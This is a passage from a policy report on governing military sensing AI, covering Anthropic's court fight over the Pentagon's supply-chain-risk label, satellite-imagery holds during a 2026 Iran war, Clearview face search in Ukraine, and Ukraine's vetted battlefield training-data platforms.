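| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
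| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Early decision | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Final decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law targets covert sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael's friendly email of 4 March weakened the government's case, as did the government's later work with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

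In her ruling, Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but on her reading it may not blacklist a company for arguing in public. She did not rule that Anthropic's limits were right.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology in wartime, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic said it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

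Much of the final decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that the word requires no bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Henderson replied in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely for being willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. These passages appear in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case.

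If the decision stands, it will affect more companies than Anthropic. Google was able to leave Project Maven in 2018 and later return as a major supplier. A company that now keeps a limit in its contract and intends to enforce it could lose its work for other defence contractors as well as its work for the Pentagon. Few suppliers could ignore that threat, and the easiest way to avoid it is to set no limits.

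On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

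### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Less is publicly known about those vendors' terms than about Anthropic's, which became public mostly because the company sued.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor, hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Google's April 2026 agreement reportedly contains exclusions on the same two subjects that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic eight weeks earlier. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not appear to have announced comparable exclusions.

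If the report about Google is accurate, the Pentagon probably objected less to the subjects of Anthropic's limits than to their wording, or to who interprets them. A contract clause can ban mass surveillance outright or ban only surveillance that is already illegal. Both would look the same in a headline, but only the outright ban would cover the million profiles built from purchased data.

Suppliers can try to protect such terms in four main ways, and each depends on somebody noticing a breach.

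| Protection | What it adds | Who could detect a breach on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits beyond the law | A ground for objecting to legal uses | Pentagon staff and contractors, unless the supplier has access |
| References to existing law | A contractual duty to obey current rules, and perhaps protection if the rules change | Pentagon lawyers, inspectors general, congressional committees |
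| Delivery only through the supplier's cloud | Control over updates, and possibly filters and a switch | The supplier, if the contract lets it see usage |
| Supplier's staff with security clearances | People who may see how the model is used | Those employees, for the projects they work on |

Cloud delivery gives a supplier the most control, as Microsoft's case showed, but that case also showed that a company can host data for years without knowing what it is. On a classified cloud, the government may also control the logs. Cloud delivery makes it harder to put the model directly into a drone that has to work without a connection, but the model could still select a target that someone then sends to the drone.

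Cleared staff could notice more than any filter could detect. They might see a project grow from a few suspects to a whole city, and understand what it was for. But they would see only the projects they were assigned to, and secrecy rules would prevent them from telling the public and perhaps even their own managers. They would need a way to report concerns to someone with the authority to act, such as an inspector general, and protection against losing their clearance for doing so.

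### Whether anyone could enforce the limits

Anthropic had written limits and a facility clearance, but neither let it see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically. Anthropic could not see the prompts that Pentagon users typed. It mostly supplied Claude through other companies' platforms, so it was a step further from the users than Microsoft had been.

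A supplier like Anthropic, without access to records, can learn about misuse only by asking or by hearing of it from others. When an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, the Pentagon treated the question as hostile. Michael's memo listed it among the reasons for distrusting Anthropic, even though the company took no action to stop the use and Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection.

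The limits had some value. An official who knows that a contract forbids a project may hesitate to propose it, a lawyer may refuse to approve it, and an employee who reports it can cite a clear rule. But these checks depend on people inside the government, and the Pentagon could have broken the terms for years without Anthropic finding out. There is no public evidence that it did.

A better check might use the monitoring tool already included in the government version of Claude, which gives each prompt a risk score. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the contract allowed it, an inspector general or an independent auditor with a clearance could see them and report to both sides whether the limits had held, without revealing any operation.

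The scores alone would not be enough. A surveillance project might consist of a million requests that each look harmless, such as summarising one person's movements. The auditor would also need to know how many different people the requests concerned, how many of them were Americans and where the data came from. For weapons, the system's design would be more useful than the prompts because it would show whether the system can fire without a person's approval.

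## Restricting commercial satellite images during the Iran war

Software can find the aircraft at an air base only if someone supplies a picture of the base. Restricting pictures is therefore another way to prevent misuse of sensing AI, and it can work even when nobody can switch off the software. US satellite companies tried this on an unusually large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, partly at their government's request. Iran could still get pictures from Chinese companies, while journalists lost a source that had helped them establish who struck the school in Minab.

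### Ways to limit satellite images

The US government's strongest power over satellite companies comes from licensing. Since 1992, every US company that runs imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the government has never formally used this power. A 2020 update to the licensing rules requires the government to apply restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

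In 2001 the Pentagon got much the same result by buying the images. Ikonos, run by the company Space Imaging, was then the only commercial satellite whose pictures showed details one metre across. On 7 October, the day US air strikes on Afghanistan began, the military's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country taken after 11 September. Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, puts the initial price at more than $1.9 million. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship", but because it was a contract with a willing seller, there was no order that anyone could challenge in court. The early phase of the war was over by the time the contract ended, about five months later.

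Buying all the commercial satellite images would be far harder now. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, and it has several competitors.

The US has also capped how sharp images may be. Since 1997 a law known as the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment has barred US companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those foreign companies sell. For more than two decades the limit was 2 metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square 2 metres wide. The number of pixels an object fills is

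pixels = length × width / (pixel width)².

A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about six pixels at 2 metres, too few to tell it from a truck.

| Pixel width | Where it applies | Pixels on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites | A quarter of one |
| 3 to 5 metres | Planet's daily images | 1 to 3 |
| 2 metres | Old US limit for Israel | 6 |
| 0.4 metres | US limit for Israel since 2020 | About 150 |
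| 0.3 metres | The sharpest commercial images | About 270 |

Kruczek writes that Airbus and a South Korean operator were selling images of Israel sharper than 2 metres by 2012, but NOAA did not relax the limit to 0.4 metres until 2020. Until then, the rule did little to keep sharper images from customers willing to buy them outside the United States.

A company can also publish its images late, or move to managed access and release them case by case. In 2026 Planet did both.

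### Planet Labs' delays and its indefinite hold

Planet's clients, who include news agencies, insurers and researchers, normally get new pictures almost immediately. A week after the war began, the company started to hold them back. The first delay did not cover Iran itself (Al-Monitor, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images by 96 hours | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
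| 11 March | Lengthened the delay to 14 days | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, backdated to 9 March | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region |
| By 4 July | Restored about 250,000 images taken since 9 March | Included nearly 800 damaged military sites in Iran |

Planet said the March delays were its own choice, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. "It is Planet's decision," a spokesperson said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet told customers that the April hold followed a US government request for all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily and indefinitely. The company expected to keep the policy until the war ended, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war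 images* (Shakil, 2026).

Backdating the hold made little sense as a security measure. Under the 14-day delay, pictures taken between 9 and 21 March should have been available by 4 April. Planet could not recall copies that customers had downloaded, even if it removed the pictures from its archive.

Planet and its main US competitor had already limited images of Gaza in 2023. But Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, told Gohd (2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*) that no company seemed to have closed off such a large region before.

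*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) describes the images restored in July. Sharp images were still missing for Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told its clients that the closed zones had shrunk significantly as tensions eased (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*).

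There is no clear evidence of a new hold on images in November, although several outlets wrote that month about US pressure on satellite companies as if it were new. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, referred to "new pressures", and Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) followed on 29 November. Both reports trace back to an opinion piece that the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs published in The New York Times on 11 November. The piece describes limits that had applied for much of the year and that Planet had by then partly lifted. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

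### Vantor's controls under its own policy

Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells some of the sharpest commercial satellite images. It also restricted access to images of parts of the Middle East, but says it did so under a policy it has had for years. During a conflict, it may limit who can order new images or buy existing ones of places where US and allied forces are operating or that their adversaries are attacking. It has never given news outlets images of US or allied forces.

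Vantor told Shakil that the US government had not contacted it, but Planet had told its customers that the government had asked every provider. Perhaps the request never reached Vantor, or Vantor does not consider what it received to be a request. Outsiders cannot tell, because the Pentagon and the main intelligence agencies would not comment.

A standing policy has one advantage over a wartime request, because a company that wrote its rules years ago cannot have designed them to hide a particular embarrassment. But Vantor's rules set out only what it "may" do, and customers cannot predict when it will act on them. In March the company promised not to delay images for journalists in its news programme. CJR reports that Vantor stopped its occasional public releases of pictures from the Gulf within days of publishing a blog post that praised the openness such images bring.

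Both companies also have a strong financial reason to do what Washington wants. US defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of revenue at some satellite companies, according to Рудич, and Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year. Planet announced its hold a month after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms. Nothing public suggests that anyone threatened Planet, but the company had a recent example of how the Pentagon could respond to a refusal.

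### What Iran could learn from the pictures

On 2 March CNN published a satellite picture of a still-smoking US operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six Americans. The picture informed the public before the Pentagon had given details of the attack, but Iran's drone crews could also have used it to confirm that they had hit the building and to see what remained standing. The first 96-hour delay was a reasonable response to that danger.

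How long a picture stays useful for targeting depends on what it shows. A fighter jet may leave within hours and an air-defence battery within days, while a radar building stays put. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that withholding images indefinitely added anything. He is probably right about aircraft and ships, but a two-week-old picture can still show which radars an attack destroyed and which the US has repaired, so there was some case for a longer delay over bases.

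The case for withholding pictures of Iran is weaker. Iran's forces do not need a satellite to see damage in their own country. Pictures of Iran might have revealed a US raid in progress, but a short delay would have prevented that. These were also the pictures outsiders most needed to check where US and Israeli missiles had landed. Lair guessed that embarrassment was the main reason for the indefinite hold, and Samson thought the hold affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. Planet attributed the government's request to "safety and operational security reasons", according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026).

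Embarrassment does not fully explain the restrictions. The first delay applied to images of the Gulf bases but not of Iran, as would be expected if the company was worried about troops. When Planet restored its archive, the images also partly supported the official account. A defence analyst at Janes, a military intelligence company, told the BBC that the damage matched US and Israeli descriptions of a large campaign against military infrastructure.

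### Chinese suppliers

CJR found no evidence in May that Iran had used images from any US company, and Iran had other sources. In September 2024 it gained access to TEE-01B, a satellite belonging to the Chinese company The Earth Eye, according to leaked Revolutionary Guard documents that the Financial Times saw and China in Space described in *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*. Another Chinese company, Chang Guang, built the satellite and has more than 100 of its own.

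One attack shows the limits of what Planet could prevent. The Space Review noted that Iranian missiles and drones reportedly damaged a US E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March. Because of the 14-day delay, the newest pictures in Planet's archive that day were from 13 March. If Iran knew where the aircraft was parked on the day of the attack, it very probably learned this from another source. It may also have aimed at a place where such aircraft usually park.

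The restrictions may still have limited Iran's access to images. Planet's fleet passes over a given base every day, while a single satellite does so only occasionally, so a buyer who loses one source must accept longer gaps between images or pay more. But Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when US companies stopped providing images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Measuring the effect would require comparing the accuracy of Iranian strikes before and after each restriction, allowing for changes in weapons and defences, but no such comparison is public.

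### MizarVision's labelled pictures

The best-known Chinese supplier in the war was MizarVision, a company founded in 2021 that has no satellites. It gets satellite images from others and uses AI to find and label what they show. It also holds a certificate that companies need to supply the Chinese military.

Its first large batch of pictures, which labelled aircraft by type and highlighted missile defences, appeared on 20 February, eight days before the war, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. On 27 February it reported 11 F-22 fighters at Israel's Ovda base. Other pictures showed seven E-3 aircraft at Prince Sultan and the positions of Patriot air-defence batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar. Iran later attacked several of the places shown, but FlightGlobal said it was unclear whether the pictures had helped.

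AI labels save time mainly when there are many pictures, because a trained analyst can count the large aircraft on one runway without help but cannot check dozens of bases every morning. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) reports that AI cuts the work from hours to minutes. Large aircraft on bare concrete are also among the easiest objects for AI to detect, although MizarVision does not appear to have published its error rates.

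The origin of MizarVision's pictures is in dispute. Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that tracks US forces, told Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" they came from US and European satellites. An analyst can check a picture's origin by estimating the satellite's position from the picture and its time stamp, then comparing that position with published orbits. MizarVision says it uses both Western and Chinese suppliers. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet says that MizarVision is not a client and that the pictures MizarVision posted during the war did not come from Planet's satellites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026).

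These statements conflict less than they seem to. Hu was talking about pictures published before the war, and Planet about pictures published during it. Vantor's denial covers its own sales, not what a customer or reseller might pass on. A satellite company can see which account ordered a picture of which place, but not where the file goes next.

On 8 May the U.S. Department of State imposed sanctions on MizarVision, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing US and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. It accuses MizarVision only of publishing images of US military activity.

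US defence intelligence officials believe that the Revolutionary Guard used MizarVision's data to improve its targeting, according to an ABC News report cited by Khomenko in *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns*. The Guard could have done this without any deal with the company, since MizarVision's posts were public. The public evidence does not show that MizarVision worked for Iran or that its pictures changed the outcome of an attack.

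The sanctions have had little visible effect. China in Space reports that MizarVision and Chang Guang publicly carried on as before, and that Chinese rules from 2021 allow companies to disregard such foreign measures. Sanctions might still discourage a Western reseller from supplying MizarVision, but they cannot stop Chinese satellites from taking pictures.

### What journalists and relief agencies lost

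Journalists could use satellite pictures of Minab early because Planet's first delay did not cover Iran. The New York Times, Bellingcat, the BBC and others used them to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and used videos to identify the missile, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). CBS News (2026) used Planet's pictures to show that strikes had also hit buildings in the neighbouring military compound.

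If the 14-day delay had applied from the start, pictures taken on the day of the strike would have come out on 14 March. Under the indefinite hold, they might have come out in July. Journalists would still have had videos and leaks from the US inquiry, but much less evidence of their own while President Trump was suggesting Iran was to blame. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said a delay mainly reduces how certain investigators can be early on.

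After April, reporters found ways around the hold. The Washington Post used pictures that Iran had released of its own strikes and checked them against older Planet pictures and blurrier European ones. It counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. But this method made American reporters depend on images that Iran had chosen. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that Planet's newer pictures would have made the analysis more precise.

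Other substitutes had limits too. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, which is affordable for one investigation but expensive for watching a region every day. The free Sentinel images can show an oil spill or a demolished town, but not a hole in a school roof, which is smaller than one of their pixels. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that a wholly AI-generated picture circulated during the two-week delay, when few recent genuine images were available for comparison.

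The limits extended far beyond US bases and covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where relief agencies use satellite images to help judge what displaced people need and whether a camp is safe. Abdel-Ghani says the limits also hindered research on possible war crimes and monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. A delay can be tolerable for such work, because a destroyed clinic or a new tunnel entrance will usually still be there two weeks later, but an indefinite hold is much more harmful.

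### Who approved users, and whether they could appeal

Planet decided who got images under managed access. It promised to release them for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest", but Kruczek noted that when the policy began, Planet had not said who would judge this or by what criteria. Vantor also decides for itself whose access to restrict. Neither company appears to have published an appeals procedure, the number of refusals or the government's role in individual decisions. A newspaper that Planet turned down could ask again or buy images from another company.

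News publishers would probably have gotten little help from a court. CJR explains that even a formal shutter-control order is largely safe from First Amendment challenges, because the government addresses it to a satellite company and not to a news publisher. A voluntary request gives a newspaper even less to challenge. Such a request also seems to avoid the 2020 requirement to keep restrictions small and short. Planet's hold covered a whole region for about three months.

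Vetting users works better for relief agencies than for news organisations. A relief agency can study a picture of a camp without publishing it, so a supplier mainly needs to check that the agency is genuine and will keep the file safe. A journalist usually wants to publish, and Iran can see what is published, so the supplier has to judge the picture itself. It could delay pictures of an air base for weeks but release pictures of a school at once. When it refuses a request, it could also give written reasons and let someone outside the company review the decision.

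The rules may soon change, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. Ballinger and Toombs fear that the plan will give officials more influence over what those companies publish. Common Space, a nonprofit co-founded by a former Maxar project manager, wants to avoid that influence by launching from a country outside US control. Its satellite would serve journalists and relief workers. The nonprofit still has to raise the money and decide how to keep its pictures from being misused.

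## Vetted access in Ukraine: face search and battlefield training data

Satellite companies limited pictures of the Iran war partly by choosing who could still have them. Ukraine has both received and granted this kind of vetted access. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the US company Clearview AI gave Ukrainian officials free use of its face-search service. In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry began letting selected companies and allies train detection software on its battlefield images.

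### From a photograph to a name

Clearview collects photographs of faces from public web pages. When a user uploads a picture, software finds the face, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts it into a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Developers train such networks on many pictures of the same people, so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists.

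The service compares the new template with every template in its database. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two templates a and b, treated as arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is usually much lower for two different people. The user sees the stored photographs that score above a threshold, with links to the pages they came from. The template contains no name, so the user takes one from the linked page, which may be a fake profile or a friend's album.

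### Why a larger database gives more false matches

Suppose a stored picture of some other person has a chance f of scoring above the threshold. In a database of N pictures,

expected false matches = N × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f at one in a billion, far stricter than most uses of face recognition need, the results are:

| Pictures in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
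|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 2 billion | 2 | 86% |
| 20 billion | 20 | Almost 100% |

Clearview's database held 20 billion faces in April 2022, according to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. About 2 billion images came from Russian social media, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI makes face biometrics service available to Ukraine Ministry of Defense*.

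The second formula treats every comparison as independent, which is not quite true. A look-alike with 50 photos online may produce 50 false matches in one search and none in the next thousand searches. In practice, false matches therefore cluster in fewer searches than the table suggests.

With a stricter threshold that allows a false match rate of one in a trillion, a search of 20 billion pictures would give 0.02 false matches on average, or about 170 over 8,600 searches. But it would miss more correct matches, especially among the dead, because injury and decay change a face. If the person being searched for has no picture in the database, every match is false.

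Checking a traveller against their passport photograph takes only one comparison, so a false match is very unlikely even at a much looser threshold. A web-wide search helps mainly when the passport may be forged, showing the traveller's real face with a false name.

### Who used Clearview, and for what

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the service in a letter to the Ukrainian government. Less than a month after Ukraine accepted, the company had created more than 200 accounts at five government agencies, whose users had run more than 5,000 searches. Ton-That showed The New York Times emails in which officials from three agencies confirmed using the tool on dead soldiers, prisoners and travellers whose papers they wanted to check. Soon afterwards, Ukrainian officials put the number of searches on dead or captured Russians alone at more than 8,600, FindBiometrics reported,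 citing The Washington Post.

Access then grew quickly. TIME reported in November 2023 that more than 1,500 officials at 18 Ukrainian agencies were using Clearview and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. By then the agencies were also using it to find suspected Ukrainian collaborators and children taken to Russia. These counts don't measure how many identifications were correct.

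The strongest case for the service is identifying the dead. The Geneva Conventions require armies to record what they can about the identity of enemy dead, and a family may otherwise wait years for news. A wrong match can lead to the wrong family being told of a death, but documents or an identity tag may reveal the mistake first. A prisoner can usually give a name to compare with the result.

Checkpoints are more dangerous, because a frightened guard may have seconds to decide and the traveller may have no way to disprove a match. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York, warned that a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths, according to Security Affairs. Ton-That answered that users should always combine the tool with other means of identification. The advice is sound, but Clearview could not see whether a guard followed it. With suspected collaborators,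 a greater danger than haste is reading too much into a correct match, since a photograph of someone beside a Russian officer may show an informer, a hostage or a cousin.

### What anyone outside checked

The agencies using the tool held most of the controls. Administrators at each agency could audit searches and add or remove accounts, Ton-That told The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Clearview had revoked no Ukrainian accounts at the time. When Ton-That asked officials about one practice, they assured him that it was not their official procedure, and he added that in wartime "those things can happen". He said Clearview could control "giving access to the right people".

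An administrator can audit searches only if the software records them. Clearview's product for police prompts users for a case number and a type of crime before each search. It is unclear whether every Ukrainian user had to enter similar information, and a soldier photographing a body may have no case number. A useful log entry would record who searched, why, which match they accepted and what other evidence they had.

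No outside body appears to have published a check of these logs, although the early ones were short enough to read in full. One person spending two minutes on each entry could review 5,000 searches in about 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. An auditor could have compared a sample of accepted matches with documents, DNA results or later prisoner exchanges to estimate the error rate for each use.

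The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tested the algorithm in 2021 and ranked it among the better ones. But NIST used databases of millions of faces, not billions, and its results do not cover a soldier's phone picture of a damaged face.

Clearview also had an interest in the project's success, which makes it a weak substitute for an outside auditor. Its CEO said in Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That* that helping Ukraine gave the company "an even greater understanding of how important our work is".

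### The people in the database

Vetting the users did not protect the people whose faces Clearview had collected. Italy's data-protection authority announced a fine of 20 million euros against the company in the same month that Ukraine began using the service. Greece and France fined it the same amount later in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. All four authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting people's photographs and turning them into biometric templates. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU.

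Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025.

These rulings concerned how the database was built. They did not bind Ukrainian agencies, and they do not show that identifying a dead soldier was wrong. Yet the database was large enough to be useful to Ukraine because of the mass collection that the regulators condemned. A narrower database of known Russian soldiers would have raised fewer objections and produced fewer false matches, but in March 2022 Ukraine had no time to build one.

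### Two platforms for battlefield data

By 2026 Ukraine had battlefield drone video that other armies wanted. More than 9,000 of its drones are in the air at a time, recording terabytes of video a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. But a developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told the outlet that images used to train AI could reveal areas of operations, tactics and targeting to an enemy.

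The ministry therefore offers the data through two closed platforms. It launched the Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software and began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Only Ukrainian developers can apply, and they must first pass a security procedure (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). More than 100 companies had access by 11 June.

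Foreign companies train their models through the other platform, Avengers Labs (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Avengers Labs comes from the team behind DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and holds 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. Britain became the first foreign partner through an agreement of 24 August. A month later, its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine now plans to combine the two platforms for work on aerial targets (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*).

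The ministry reports that software trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Like the Pentagon's 60% figure for Maven, this number does not account for false alarms, and it applies only to the war in Ukraine.

### Who gets in, and what stays inside

The rules for Avengers Labs come from Resolution No. 310, which Ukraine's cabinet adopted on 12 March 2026. A company must have no owners or managers with links to Russia, own no business there, be free of sanctions and stay out of occupied territory, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, lists further conditions. For example, applicants can qualify as existing defence suppliers or through an official register of bidders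 and contractors. The ministry has 30 days to review a proposal.

Foreign defence authorities can also get access, unless they belong to Russia, a state with serious gaps in its money-laundering controls, or a state under EU restrictions on arms transfers. The last exclusion is the closest to a test of conduct, because the EU often imposes arms embargoes over repression or aggression. The other criteria mostly test whether an applicant might pass secrets to Russia, which is the ministry's most urgent worry. A company can meet all of them and still build a detector that mistakes farmers for infantry.

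Controls on the data are stricter. According to Asters, the resolution bars direct access that would let a user extract, copy or transfer the ministry's material. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay. In March the programme had promised data updated almost in real time, which could be consistent with the delay if new frames arrive constantly but each one is held before release.

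Most of this is known only from the ministry's own statements. Military Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026) reports Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko as saying that the platform's security follows NIST standards and that Big Four consulting firms audit it every year. He said this in February, only weeks after the ministry set up the platform, so he may have meant the older DELTA system or future plans. No audit report seems to be public. A security audit would test whether intruders can reach the data, but would reveal little about what approved companies build with it.

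### Who owns the trained models

The published rules do not settle who owns a model a company has trained. Each access agreement must define the territory and period of permitted use, confidentiality, the use of subcontractors, liability for breaches and how compliance is monitored. These terms govern access to the ministry's software. Whether they also cover the resulting model depends on contracts that are not public. A separate government policy of April 2026 stresses that defence contracts should state who owns the results and who may use them. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* noted in November that public releases about the Dataroom still did not specify data rights or commercial terms.

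The resolution counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, which the ministry may export with a permit from Ukraine's export-control service. It is less clear whether a British company needs the same permit to take home a model it trained itself. In July Ukraine also approved a general procedure for selling weapons and defence technology to partner countries, as Rozouvan describes in *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*. The Dataroom itself may become a way to pass proven algorithms to allies, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*.

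Britain has already begun to reuse Ukrainian data outside the war. The British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot that uses this data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor. Its first task is to guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", and the government suggests airports and prisons as later users. Kyiv signed the agreement, so this is not misuse of its data. But none of Ukraine's published vetting criteria concerns British protesters, and protecting them would be up to British law.

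### Why a model escapes controls on its data

The two arrangements control different things.

| | Clearview in Ukraine | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| User | Clearview admits agencies, whose administrators manage the accounts | The ministry vets companies and signs agreements with them |
| Query | Administrators can audit searches | Companies work inside a secure perimeter |
| Data | Clearview keeps the database | Companies may not copy or download the frames |
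| Result | The user keeps the names and photographs found | Public rules leave control of the trained model unclear |

Clearview can stop a user's searches by closing the account, and the Ukrainian ministry can stop a company from training more models there in the same way. Earlier search results stay in the files, however, and any model the company has already taken away still works.

During training, software runs the model on a frame, compares its detections with the labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the weights hold much of the useful information in the frames, but not the frames themselves. At one megabyte each, 5 million frames take up 5 terabytes. A detector with 25 million weights of two bytes each takes up 50 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth as much, and fits easily on a drone.

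A trained detector usually has to run on the drone itself. Britain particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. The models most in demand are therefore also the hardest to supervise, because a detector that needed authorization from a server in Kyiv would be useless in those conditions.

Whoever holds the weights can copy them, lower the detection threshold or retrain the model on other vehicles or uniforms. They can also run it on their own video and use its detections as labels to train a second model, which would contain none of the original weights. A contract can forbid all this, and a vetted company that broke it could lose its reputation and future access, but the contract would not bind an enemy who recovered the weights from a crashed drone.

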